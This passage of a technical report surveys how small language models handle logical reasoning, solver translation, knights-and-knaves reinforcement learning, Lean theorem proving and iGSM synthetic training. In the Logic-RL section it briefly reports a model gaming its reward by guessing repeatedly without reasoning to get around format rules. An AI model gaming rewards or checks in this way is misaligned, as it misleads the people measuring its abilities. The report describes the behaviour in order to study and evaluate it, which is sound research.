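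Fine-tuning reduced Gemma's syntax errors on FOLIO but apparently not its rate of errors in meaning. Before fine-tuning, 118 of its 203 translations ran, and 67 of those gave the right answer. Afterwards, 134 ran and 75 gave the right answer, so the share of right answers among the translations that ran stayed at about 56%. On ProofWriter, that share rose from 78% to 98%.

Qwen3-4B's much larger gain on FOLIO comes mostly from fixing bad formatting. Only 13 of its translations ran before fine-tuning. Thatikonda and colleagues note that this model tends to produce very long chains of reasoning, and they allowed it only 1,000 tokens.

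They also tried splitting the translation into two stages. Normally the model writes the list of predicates and all the formulas in one go, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. One model got stuck writing IsFavorite(x, y) over and over. In two-stage inference, the model first writes only the predicates, then receives the problem again with its list and writes the formulas. Between the stages, a second small model can check that each predicate has a consistent number of arguments.

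Using two stages helped most on unfamiliar problems that still followed templates. ProntoQA is a computer-generated test with invented nouns such as "jumpus", and none of the models had trained on it. With two stages, the share of Qwen3-4B's ProntoQA translations that ran rose from 62.2% to 80.6%, and its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 64.4%. On FOLIO, Gemma gained four points, Qwen3-4B lost two and the other two models hardly changed. Splitting the work helps a model keep to the format but doesn't help it much in understanding the sentences.

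### Why sentences written by people are harder

Large models also translate natural wording less accurately. In *From Hypothesis to Premises*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 translate problems from several tests and used the solvers' final answers to estimate how many translations were right. The estimates were 90.5% for ProntoQA, 83.4% for ProofWriter, 73.8% for FOLIO and 43.0% for AR-LSAT, a set of questions from the American law school admission test.

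A program that generates a sentence from a formula puts words such as "if", "all" or "not" in predictable places. People express the same logic less explicitly. "Unable" contains a negation, for example, and Putra and colleagues' translator sometimes rewrote "John is unable to walk" as the negation of "John is not unable to walk", then tried to translate that sentence and never finished. People also leave out facts that readers already know. If the premise is that John is Alice's father and the conclusion is that he is her parent, a solver needs an extra rule that fathers are parents.

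Putra and colleagues designed their method to rule out syntax errors. A language model identifies the outermost structure of a sentence, such as "all" or "or", and splits off the parts inside it. It repeats this on each part until only simple statements remain. A conventional program then assembles the formula, so the brackets and quantifiers are always in valid places. With this method built into Logic-LM, 99% of translations ran for all 13 models they tested. Here are the accuracies for six of them:

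| Model | Parameters | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 38% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 47% | 38% |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 58% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 68% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 91% | 38% |
| Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 90% | 41% |

On ProofWriter, larger models generally translate more accurately. On FOLIO, scores are very low and barely change between one billion and 27 billion parameters. About 39% of the conclusions in FOLIO's training problems are true, so a program that always answered "true" would do about as well as the models.

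However, the method probably causes much of this. It translates each sentence separately, so it can miss connections such as the one between "father" and "parent". With a rival method that only forces the output to obey a grammar, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored 61% on FOLIO. The models of up to three billion parameters scored between 8% and 27% with that method, largely because few of their translations ran.

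Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya (2025), in *LOGICPO*, also found that separate translation works badly. GPT-3.5 solved 6.9% of FOLIO problems when it translated them one sentence at a time and 51.8% when it translated each problem as a whole. They therefore trained small models on whole problems:

1. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters wrote 30 translations of each of FOLIO's 1,004 training problems.
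2. Prover9 worked out the answer that each translation gave. The researchers selected 16,962 translations with the right answer and fine-tuned the small models on them.
3. They then trained the models on 10,000 pairs, each with one translation that gave the right answer and one that gave a wrong answer or did not run. This made translations like the first more likely and those like the second less likely.

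The next table shows how many translations ran and how many also gave the right answer. GPT-4's figures come from LINC, which used eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Ran | Right answer | Right answer among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, two examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 10.3% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, trained | 80.7% | 50.9% | 63% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (4 billion), two examples in the prompt | 21.6% | 6.4% | 30% |
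| Phi-3.5-mini, trained | 90.9% | 61.5% | 68% |
| GPT-4 (far larger) | 87.1% | 64.0% | 73% |

Vishwanadha and colleagues' trained four-billion-parameter model scores within three points of GPT-4 and well above the 30% to 41% that Thatikonda and colleagues found on almost the same FOLIO problems. The training data may be the main reason for the gap between the two studies, though they also used different models and settings. Vishwanadha and colleagues trained on about 17,000 translations of FOLIO problems, while most of Thatikonda and colleagues' training examples came from ProofWriter.

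The scores on ProofWriter support this explanation. Vishwanadha and colleagues' Phi model scored 65.3% without training on ProofWriter, while Thatikonda and colleagues' newer Phi model scored 97.8% after training on it. Small models can evidently learn to translate a particular style of writing, but they can apply only part of that skill to another style.

Small models also depend on fine-tuning to translate sentences into other formal languages. One is temporal logic, which states what must happen before or after something else. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* reports that only large cloud models produced usable translations without fine-tuning.

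The paper, from 2026, therefore fine-tunes models with half a billion to three billion parameters before comparing them with its own translator.

### Right answers from wrong translations

All these scores count a translation as correct if the solver's final answer is correct. With only three possible answers, a bad translation will often pass. One of Vishwanadha and colleagues' training examples is about the SAT, an American college entrance test. The problem states that the original SAT did not match what schools teach and that the 2016 version matches it more closely. The accepted translation includes these two premises:

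- ∀x (SAT(x) ∧ ¬Aligned(x))
- ∀x (SAT(x) ∧ IntroducedIn2016(x) → Aligned(x))

The first premise means that everything is an SAT and does not match what schools teach. The conclusion to test is that anything introduced in 2016 matches what schools teach. This conclusion follows because anything introduced in 2016 is an SAT by the first premise and therefore matches by the second. The answer, "true", is correct, so the translation went into the training data as a good example.

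Vishwanadha and colleagues checked 48 of the trained Phi model's translations that had led to the correct answer, "true". In six, the model had mistranslated "either ... or". For example, one premise was that James either takes the database course or has a part-time job at the university. The model used the ordinary logical "or", which allows both to be true, while FOLIO's translation allows only one. The difference did not affect the answer to that problem. If another premise had been that James takes the course, FOLIO's version would have implied that he doesn't have the job, while the model's version would have left open whether he has it.

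Other errors change the meaning completely. One sentence says that if something called Rock is neither a fly nor a bird, then it neither flies nor breathes. Two of the trained models negated the whole conditional instead of only its first half. The negation of "if A then B" is "A and not B", so their formula implies that Rock is a fly or a bird, which the original sentence does not imply.

After training, most of the Phi model's remaining errors involved meaning rather than syntax. Among 48 FOLIO problems that the model got wrong, the researchers attributed 14 failures to syntax, 20 to mistakes with information stated in the text, and 13 to missing background knowledge.

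### When a solver is worth using

A solver does the deduction for the model, but the model must first translate the problem into formal language, so a solver helps only if the deduction is harder than the translation. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compared reasoning with and without a solver using GPT-4o, which has far more than four billion parameters.

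The solver helped most on Zebra puzzles. Each puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in features such as name, pet and favourite drink, and gives clues for working out who has what. H houses and F features allow (H!)^F arrangements, or 331,776 for four of each. The clues are short and explicit, but finding the arrangement can take a lot of trial and error. GPT-4o solved 28.2% of the puzzles with a chain of thought and 71.7% when it wrote the clues as constraints for a Python solver.

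EntailmentBank gave the opposite result. GPT-4o scored 81.8% with a chain of thought and 27.4% when it translated the problems into Prolog, a logic programming language. The problems require a model to reach a conclusion by combining several facts written in ordinary and sometimes complicated sentences. The deductions are short but often depend on unstated knowledge.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because GPT-4o had a worked example for the Zebra programs but not for the EntailmentBank ones. Without the example, its Zebra score with Python was 38.1%.

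The other model He and Wang tested, CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters, scored 22.1% on GSM8K school arithmetic with a chain of thought, much lower than GPT-4o. With the Python solver, it solved 35.2% of the Zebra puzzles, more than GPT-4o solved without one. A weaker model may therefore gain more from a solver, if it can translate the problem. The FOLIO results suggest that models below four billion parameters have trouble translating sentences written by people.

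### Judging arguments without a solver

Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, tested three skills separately:

- **Translation.** The model receives a sentence and a list of symbols, and writes the formula. Z3 checks whether it is equivalent to the correct one.
- **Countermodels.** The model receives an invalid argument, already in formulas, and has to describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
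- **Validity.** The model receives several premises and six possible conclusions in sentences, and has to pick out exactly those that must follow.

A countermodel can be very small. The argument "Every F is a G, and *a* is a G, so *a* is an F" has one with just two objects, 0 and 1. Both objects are Gs, only 0 is an F, and *a* is object 1. Both premises are true, but *a* is not an F, so the argument is invalid.

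The researchers also wrote the translation and validity problems in nonsense words based on Lewis Carroll's, such as "All raths are uffish", to check whether models were relying on knowledge of the world. Scores barely changed, so familiar subject matter doesn't explain the models' success. Averaged across the models, validity scores were 83.0% in English and 84.4% in nonsense, and translation scores were 70.7% in English and 69.2% in nonsense.

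The models in this main test all had more than four billion parameters. Those without special training in reasoning were good at judging validity but poor at constructing countermodels, which show why a conclusion fails. GPT-4o scored 86.3% on validity and 10.0% on countermodels. OpenAI's o3, which was built for long reasoning, scored 98.8% on validity, 98.7% on countermodels and 95.3% on translation.

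If a small model fails at logic because it misunderstands the sentences, teaching it to translate them should improve its judgements of validity. A further experiment with Llama-3.2-3B comes close to testing this directly. Rabern and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100,000 translations, on 100,000 countermodels, or on both, then tested it on 300 English problems of each kind.

| Training | Translation | Countermodels | Validity |
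|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| Translations | 95.0% | 0.0% | 39.7% |
| Countermodels | 4.3% | 23.0% | 32.0% |
| Both | 95.7% | 22.7% | 21.3% |

After training on translations, the model wrote the right formula for 95.0% of sentences, but its validity score rose by only three points, which could easily be chance with 300 problems. A problem with four premises and six possible conclusions has ten sentences, so if errors were independent, the model would translate all ten correctly about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A solver working from those translations would probably have beaten the model's own score of 39.7%.

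The drop in validity score to 21.3% after training on both skills was mostly due to a change in the format of the model's answers, not a loss of logical ability. The fine-tuned model often wrote long derivations or copied out the options without choosing one. Only 61.0% of its responses contained a usable answer, compared with 97.3% before training. Among the usable answers, accuracy changed little, from 37.7% to 35.0%.

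The same problem could hide an improvement in the model trained only on translations. If only 61% of its responses were usable, its score of 39.7% would mean that about 65% of the usable answers were right. If nearly all were usable, there was no real improvement. The joint run makes the second possibility more likely, because that model translated equally well and its usable answers were no better than before.

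The experiment also shows that learning to translate sentences into formulas on request does not automatically teach a model to use the translation to solve a problem. None of the training examples showed the model how to judge validity from formulas, but it might still learn to combine the two skills.

The countermodel results avoid this difficulty because those problems contain no English. The untrained model solved none of them, and after training on 100,000 examples it still failed on 77%. These failures must therefore come from the formal problem or the answer format.

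### Practice on knights and knaves

Reinforcement learning can train deduction itself. Many researchers use puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A program can generate any number of these puzzles, control their difficulty and check the answers.

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Zoey claims that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver claims that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey is a knight, then Oliver is a knave and both halves of his claim are false. An "if and only if" claim with two false halves is true, but a knave cannot make a true claim, so Zoey must be a knave. Her claim is therefore false, which makes Oliver a knight, and his own claim is true, as a knight's must be.

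A puzzle with n people has 2^n possible combinations of knights and knaves, so three people give 8 and seven give 128. Adding people doesn't necessarily make each statement harder to read, but it gives the model more cases to consider and more statements to keep consistent.

Xie and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. The model is larger than this report's limit for a small model. It gained 2 points for a completely right answer and lost 1.5 for a wrong one, or 2 if the answer was missing or unreadable. It also gained a point for following the required format and lost one for breaking it. The researchers had to tighten the format rules because the model learned to get around them, for example by guessing repeatedly without any reasoning. During training, its average response grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000.

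Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, used the same rewards on a model with three billion parameters, the smallest size in these studies. They found a weakness in the usual training method, which compares each attempt with the average of its group. A token's effect on the parameters is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.1 has about nine times the effect of one with a probability of 0.9. The large changes from unlikely tokens can outweigh the smaller ones from likely tokens, and likely tokens in successful attempts often became less likely when they should have become more likely.

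One of their remedies multiplies each token's advantage by 0.3p + 0.7. This gives a weight of 0.73 to the unlikely token in the example and 0.97 to the likely one. Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, developed another weighting based on the model's confidence in each token. They report these scores for Qwen2.5-3B by number of people:

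| Method | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 7% |
| Usual reinforcement learning | 63% | 47% | 32% | 37% | 29% | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues' weighting | 65% | 60% | 54% | 44% | 36% | 52% |
| Le and colleagues' weighting | 76% | 76% | 61% | 59% | 44% | 63% |

Before training, the model did little better than guessing. Some of its failures may have been answers in the wrong format, but the wording probably doesn't explain the rest, because the statements are short and follow templates. The average rose to 63% after training that rewarded right answers but taught the model nothing directly about language. Most of the gain probably came from learning to work through the cases, although the model may also have become better at interpreting phrases such as "if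 and only if".

The best three-billion-parameter model still solves only 44% of the puzzles with seven people, compared with 76% of those with three. If it had the same independent chance of identifying each person correctly, its score on three people would imply about 91% accuracy per person and a score of 53% on seven people. Its actual score is somewhat lower, but that doesn't show that its method stops working on larger puzzles, because they can also require more work per person. Model size helps here too, since a seven-billion-parameter model trained in the same way scored 84% on seven people.

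None of these results for three-billion-parameter models covers puzzles with more than seven people. Xie and colleagues' larger model trained on no eight-person puzzles, but its score on them rose from 1% to 67% after training. That is below its 80% on seven-person puzzles, but far too high for a model that had only memorised the answers to its training puzzles.

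## Writing proofs that a computer can check

A proof is harder to mark than an AIME answer, because many different arguments can establish the same theorem, and any step can be wrong. Lean can check the steps of a proof written in its language, but the theorem must be written in Lean too, so a person or a model first has to translate the problem.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, use a school problem as an example. Some children share 12 sweets and each gets 4, so how many children are there? The claim that the answer is 3 fits on one line of Lean, together with its proof:

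`theorem kids (n : ℕ) (h : 4 * n = 12) : n = 3 := by omega`

The brackets introduce a natural number n and a hypothesis h that 4n = 12. The claim follows the colon, and the proof follows `:=`. `omega` is a tactic, a command that carries out one or more proof steps. This one runs a built-in routine for whole-number arithmetic. If we change the 3 to a 6, Lean reports an error.

In Lin, Zhang and colleagues' example, an automatic translator dropped the condition that each child gets four sweets. It kept only the requirement that the answer divides 12, which amounts to this:

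`theorem kids : 3 ∣ 12 := by decide`

The statement compiles, meaning that Lean finds no error in it, and the proof is valid. But `6 ∣ 12` also has a valid proof, so the theorem doesn't establish that there are three children. Like the solvers for first-order logic, Lean works only from the formal statement, so it cannot detect a mismatch with the original problem.

Even a literal translation can be wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its end points.) The correct Lean version adds the hypothesis that the set is not empty. Without it, the statement still compiles but is false, because the empty set is compact and has no point where a function could reach a maximum. The English sentence leaves this condition out because mathematicians take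 it for granted, so a translator has to know to add it.

### Proving a statement that is already formal

Most small provers receive the formal statement and only have to prove it. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, describe how they trained one with eight billion parameters, about twice this report's limit for a small model. The core of the training is a loop:

1. Collect formal statements, many of them translated automatically from ordinary maths problems.
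2. Have a model write proofs of them, with its reasoning. In the first round, two existing provers did this, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 671 billion.
3. Run every proof through Lean and keep those that pass.
4. Fine-tune the new model on these proofs, then return to step 2 with the improved model.

The loop needs no proofs written by people, and the statements don't have to be true. When a proof attempt failed, the researchers extracted its unfinished parts and used them as new, easier problems. Some of these might be false, so they also added the opposite of each one. They also had a language model write easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones.

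The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when Lean accepted its proof. Half of the training inputs asked for a complete proof, and the other half asked the model to correct a failed one using Lean's error messages. Late in training, the model became more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but its attempts became so similar that it was less likely to succeed at least once in 32 attempts. The researchers therefore averaged the trained model's parameters with those of an earlier version, which restored some of the variety.

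The table below gives the share of miniF2F's 244 test problems that each model proved. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest prover in the table within the four-billion-parameter limit. Two smaller provers date from 2025. Project Numina's *Kimina-Prover-RL-0.6B* reports the score of the smallest, and AI-MO's *kimina prover rl* reports the score of a version with 1.7 billion parameters.

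| Prover | Parameters | 32 attempts | Best reported score (attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 71.3% | not given |
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 76.6% | not given |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 4 billion | 86.1% | 89.8% (2,048) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 7 billion | 75.6% | 82.0% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 8 billion | 84.6% | 90.2% (8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 32 billion | 89.8% | 93.0% (2,048) |
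| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192) |

Small provers have improved quickly. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter prover reached 63.5% in August 2024, using 32 searches with 6,400 generations each. The 0.6-billion-parameter model beats that score with 32 attempts, though the two results may come from different versions of the test.

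These are pass@k scores, so they are not comparable with the pass@1 scores for AIME. But a high pass@k is more useful here, because Lean can automatically check which attempts are valid proofs. Generating many attempts takes a lot of computation. Pythagoras-Prover may write up to 30,000 tokens per attempt, so 32 attempts at one problem can take nearly a million tokens.

Like the small models that solve AIME problems, Pythagoras-Prover-4B learned from larger ones. Leang and colleagues began with about 850,000 machine-translated problems, and a 32-billion-parameter Goedel prover found valid proofs for 28% of them. Other models then wrote simpler versions of many failed problems, each aimed at the step that had caused the error. Of these simpler versions, 79% yielded valid proofs.

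Once the 4-billion-parameter model had been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, another model altered each training statement in five ways, for example by generalising it or turning one step into a separate lemma. The 4-billion-parameter model wrote a proof for each new statement and then trained on its own proofs. Checking them all in Lean would have taken too much compute, so some of the proofs it trained on were wrong. In a sample of 2,000, 87.8% passed the check.

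Leang and colleagues made similar changes to the miniF2F test problems, and the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 86.1% to 83.2%. The model can't be relying mainly on memorised proofs of the exact test statements, although its training had prepared it for this kind of change.

Proving theorems in Lean tests a model's command of Lean as well as its mathematical ability. When Leang and colleagues sorted the errors in the failed proofs, about 46% involved fields that don't exist, mismatched types, properties that Lean could not infer or unknown names. These are often mistakes in using Lean or its mathematics library, Mathlib, and a model could make them even with the right idea for a proof. Provers therefore also have trouble with language, and there is far less text in Lean than in English for them to learn from.

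However, Lean's tactics can do some of the mathematics. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, note that earlier provers relied heavily on Lean's automatic solvers. The longest miniF2F proof by the first Goedel prover had about ten lines. Later models write proofs of several hundred lines, so they must be planning more of the argument themselves.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, instead built a prover that checks its proof in Lean after every tactic. Lean returns what remains to be proved, and the model uses this to choose the next tactic. If a proof by induction splits into two cases, the program can search for a proof of each separately. They trained the model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and finally on its own successful proofs. It solved 50.8% of miniF2F in 16 attempts.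 Pythagoras-Prover-4B scored far higher, but pretraining the base model behind one stronger prover took about a thousand times as much computation as all of NanoProof's training. Evidently, a prover can solve many competition problems without pretraining on a huge amount of general text.

Scores are much lower on more advanced mathematics than on miniF2F. PutnamBench has 672 problems from an American university competition. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), a prover with about eight billion parameters solved 25 of them, the most for its size, while Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 93 in 2,048 attempts. On the research-level theorems in *RLMEval* (2025), DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 8.8% in 128 attempts. By comparison, Lin, Zhang and colleagues cite recent work on formally verified proofs that includes a 2026 OpenAI paper on the research problem of whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations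 of fluid flow can blow up in finite time.

### Turning the wording into a formal statement

*MiniF2F* (2021) reports that trained practitioners took about 15 minutes to formalise a problem, and about half as long to review a formal statement. A formaliser is a language model that translates problems into formal statements. Lin, Tang and colleagues tested two formalisers on 300 competition problems. The Kimina formaliser, which has seven billion parameters, produced 161 acceptable statements. Their own, which reasons about the problem before translating it, produced 228.

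There is much less evidence on formalisers under four billion parameters. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) trains a two-billion-parameter formaliser. A second model translates its Lean statement back into English, and the score depends on how similar the result is to the original English. This doesn't directly measure whether the Lean statement is correct, because the two English sentences could be very similar even if one lacks an essential word such as "nonempty".

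Grading formal statements is difficult because one English statement may have several correct translations. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) has no reference translations for its 227 textbook statements. Researchers therefore often ask another language model to judge whether the Lean version means the same as the English. *MathForm* (2026) uses the same judging prompt to select the training data, provide part of the reward and grade the final model. If the judge tends to overlook some kind of error, training could reward that error and the final score would not reveal it.

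Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts check an automated judge's assessments of translations of the miniF2F test problems. They let two formalisers, Herald and Kimina, make up to 128 attempts at each problem. The judge approved 97.5% of Herald's translations, while the experts approved 62.7%. For Kimina, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

Some of this gap may arise because the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled, whereas the judge seems to have had up to 128 chances to approve one. Even if it rarely accepted a wrong translation, more attempts would make it more likely to accept at least one. With a single attempt per problem, the judge was too strict, approving 58.6% of the Kimina translations when the experts approved 88.1%.

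Other tests check for specific signs of a bad translation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) changes one number in a problem and checks whether the Lean version changes to match. It may not if the model is reproducing a familiar problem from memory.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues use the weakness in the example about the sweets to find wrong formal statements. If a problem has only one right answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. They trained provers with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to look for such proofs, and found them for 6.1% of the statements written by formalisers with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The true error rate is probably higher, because a wrong statement may still allow only one answer, or the prover may fail to find the second proof.

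They also gave the 225 statements they had caught to two large language models. Both models approved 17 of them, then changed their verdicts when told that two different answers had valid proofs.

### From the wording to a checked proof

Ospanov and colleagues combined translation and proving. The system received each miniF2F problem in ordinary language, a formaliser translated it, and a prover made 32 attempts to prove the translated statement. The system earned no credit for proving an oversimplified version of the problem, such as one that covers only non-negative numbers when the original covers all real numbers.

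The researchers found that miniF2F's English and Lean statements disagreed for more than half of the problems, and that 16 of the Lean statements were impossible to prove. They made two corrected versions. In one, the English states the answer wherever the Lean statement contains it, so the model only has to prove it. The other restores the original wording of the competition problems, so the model often has to find the answer or pick it from several choices.

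The table compares the provers' scores when they received the correct formal statement with their scores when the Kimina formaliser produced the statement from the wording. All the models have seven or eight billion parameters.

| Version of miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, statement given | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from wording | Goedel-Prover-V2, statement given | Goedel-Prover-V2, from wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
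| Original | 73.4% | 40.2% | 82.0% | 49.2% |
| Corrected, answer stated | 68.1% | 60.2% | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, competition wording | 64.4% | 52.5% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the best result on the original problems as about 36%, but the Goedel prover reached 49.2%. Starting from the wording lowered its score by 33 points on the original test, but by less than five on the corrected version with the answers stated. Much of the apparent difficulty of formalising came from faults in the test, not from the models.

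When the wording included the answer, proving the problems was harder than stating them correctly. The experts approved 91.0% of the Kimina formaliser's translations, so about 9% of the problems failed at translation. Another 21% (91.0 − 69.7) had a correct statement that the Goedel prover could not prove.

With the competition wording, the experts approved only 75.4% of the translations. About 25% of the problems failed at translation, while 14% were stated correctly but not proved, so stating the problem was harder than proving it. The split is approximate because the scoring gave credit for mild simplifications.

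P(R | F), the chance of a proof given a correct statement, was about 77% when the wording included the answer and 82% with the competition wording. The second figure is probably higher because problems that are harder to translate also tend to be harder to prove, so fewer of the hard ones reached the prover with a correct statement. Neither figure is close enough to 100% to support the comprehension reading, even though these models are larger than the small models the claim is about.

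A prover can also fail because a problem was translated incorrectly into formal language. Lin, Tang and colleagues had people check a sample of the problems that remained unsolved in an older machine-translated collection, and over 80% had incorrect formal statements. A prover's score on such a collection would greatly understate its ability.

Leaving the answer blank causes another difficulty, because the model can fill it in by restating the question. Asked to find all real x with x² = 4, it can answer "the set of all x with x² = 4". Lean accepts this because it is true, even though the model hasn't solved the equation.

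Lin, Zhang and colleagues tested a system that uses small models for every step except formalising the problems. Qwen3.5-0.8B wrote eight ordinary solutions to each of 630 competition problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model, translated the problems into Lean. A 1.7-billion-parameter prover then had up to eight attempts to prove one of the answers, or to propose and prove a new one.

The system proved the right answer to 40.5% of the problems. The most common of the eight original answers was right for 52.9%, so the small models could find many correct answers that they could not prove in Lean. When the researchers used the proved answer where there was one and the most common answer otherwise, accuracy rose to 59.8%.

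## Small models trained from scratch on generated problems

Most of the models described so far learned from so much text that nobody knows everything in it. When such a model solves a problem, that text may have included a near copy with different numbers. Some researchers rule this out by writing a program that generates problems and training a new model only on those. They can then keep the test problems out of the training data and set the difficulty by choosing how many steps each problem takes.

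In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on generated school arithmetic problems. GSM8K has far too few training problems for this. GPT-4 could have written variations on them, but these would probably have added few new kinds of solution. The researchers therefore built iGSM, a generator that can produce as many problems as a model needs.

### How iGSM builds a problem

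The generator starts from hierarchies such as ecosystems, creatures, organs and cells, with about 100 items at each level. For each problem, it picks a few items and sets which contain which. Each link defines a quantity, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh. The generator then makes each quantity depend on up to four others, or gives it a random number. It writes one sentence per quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question.

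A small example comes from Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. It asks how many organs a salt marsh has. (The ileum is part of the intestine, and the generator doesn't care how many of them a real manatee has.)

| Quantity | Where its value comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea in each manatee | stated as 18 | 18 |
| Manatees in each salt marsh | stated as 3 more than the ilea in each manatee | 21 |
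| Salivary glands in each manatee | stated as equal to the manatees in each salt marsh | 21 |
| Organs in each manatee | not stated; ilea plus salivary glands | 39, which becomes 16 |
| Organs in each salt marsh | not stated; manatees times organs in each manatee | 336, which becomes 14 |
| Walruses in each estuary | stated as 2 | irrelevant to the question |

iGSM keeps the arithmetic easy by replacing every number with its remainder after division by 23, so 39 becomes 16 and 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14.

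The problem is really a graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that depends on it:

- ilea → manatees
- manatees → salivary glands
- ilea and salivary glands → organs in each manatee
- manatees and organs in each manatee → organs in each salt marsh

No arrow leads from the walruses to the answer, so the generator leaves them out when it uses the graph to write a model solution. The solution defines each of the other quantities after the ones it depends on, starting with "Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18." It has five operations, counting a plain assignment or a copy as one. The number of operations is the main measure of difficulty.

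The problem doesn't include the fact that ilea and salivary glands are organs, so a model has to learn it from seeing the same words in many other problems.

### Problems longer than any in training

Ye and colleagues mainly used a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, starting from random values. In their medium setting, they trained it on problems with up to 15 operations and 20 stated quantities. A solution's template is what remains after its names and numbers are removed. Problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion templates, far more than the model could memorise, and the researchers kept the test problems' templates out of the training data.

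The model solved 99.1% of new problems with 15 operations and 76.8% of those with 23, although it had trained only on problems with 15 or fewer. A solution counted only if a program confirmed that every step and the answer were correct. In a harder setting, where training problems had up to 21 operations, the best run solved 84.3% of problems with 32 operations.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model learned some reasoning skill instead of memorising templates. The results rule out recall of whole solutions. But if each operation had the same independent chance of success at both lengths, a score of 99.1% on 15 operations would imply about 98.6% on 23. The actual drop is much steeper, so the model's method works less well outside its training range. Longer texts may explain part of the drop, since the training texts were 768 tokens long and the tests allowed up to 2,048.

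The researchers also gave similar problems to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are far larger. They simplified the wording further, used remainders after division by 5, and put five worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o still scored close to chance on problems with 11 or more operations, and GPT-4 Turbo on problems with 9 or more. Most of the failures the researchers show came from calculating quantities the question did not need, or from trying to calculate a quantity before having everything it depended on, rather than from misreading sentences.

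### What the model works out before it writes

The small model's solutions almost never contain an unnecessary step. In the manatee problem, this means skipping the walruses, which requires working out what the answer depends on before writing anything. Ye and colleagues looked for this information in the model's hidden states with probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact about the problem from a hidden state. For each fact, the procedure was:

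1. Freeze the trained model's parameters.
2. Cut the text off at a chosen point, such as the end of the question, and add the name of one quantity between two special markers.
3. Take the last layer's hidden state at the final marker, and train a linear classifier to predict the fact from it. A small adjustable change to the input layer lets the model cope with the unfamiliar format.
4. Repeat the training on a model with random parameters. If the probe does much worse there, its success must come mostly from what the trained model has learned.

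The six probes predicted whether the answer depends on a quantity, whether one quantity depends on another, whether the model has already calculated a quantity, what its value is, whether the model could calculate it next, and whether it is both possible and useful to calculate next.

The first probe, applied at the end of the question before the model had begun its solution, was right for 99.8% of quantities in problems with 15 operations and 94.7% in problems with 23. These figures somewhat overstate how well the model separates needed quantities from irrelevant ones, because a probe that always answered "needed" would also do well. Puduppully and colleagues found that problems with 20 operations state, on average, fewer than two irrelevant quantities. A better test keeps the text of the problem but asks about a different quantity, which usually makes more of the stated quantities irrelevant.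 The probe was right 93% to 96% of the time on this test.

The second probe, for whether one quantity depends on another, was right more than 99% of the time even before the question appeared. It also worked for quantities that turned out to be irrelevant. Ye and colleagues call this a skill that the training data never required, because the solutions only mention relevant quantities. Training might still encourage it, since a model that has already worked out the dependencies can quickly handle whatever question follows. But the probe was also right about 98% of the time or more when the question came first and the model could have ignored the irrelevant quantities from the start.

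The probes also predict some of the model's errors. On problems of 15 operations with a changed question, the model included 332 irrelevant quantities in solutions that were otherwise correct. For 227 of them (68%), the probe had already classed the quantity as needed before the solution began. Over all quantities in these problems, the probe was wrong only 6.6% of the time. Most of the unnecessary steps therefore come from a mistake the model made before it started writing, rather than from chance in sampling tokens.

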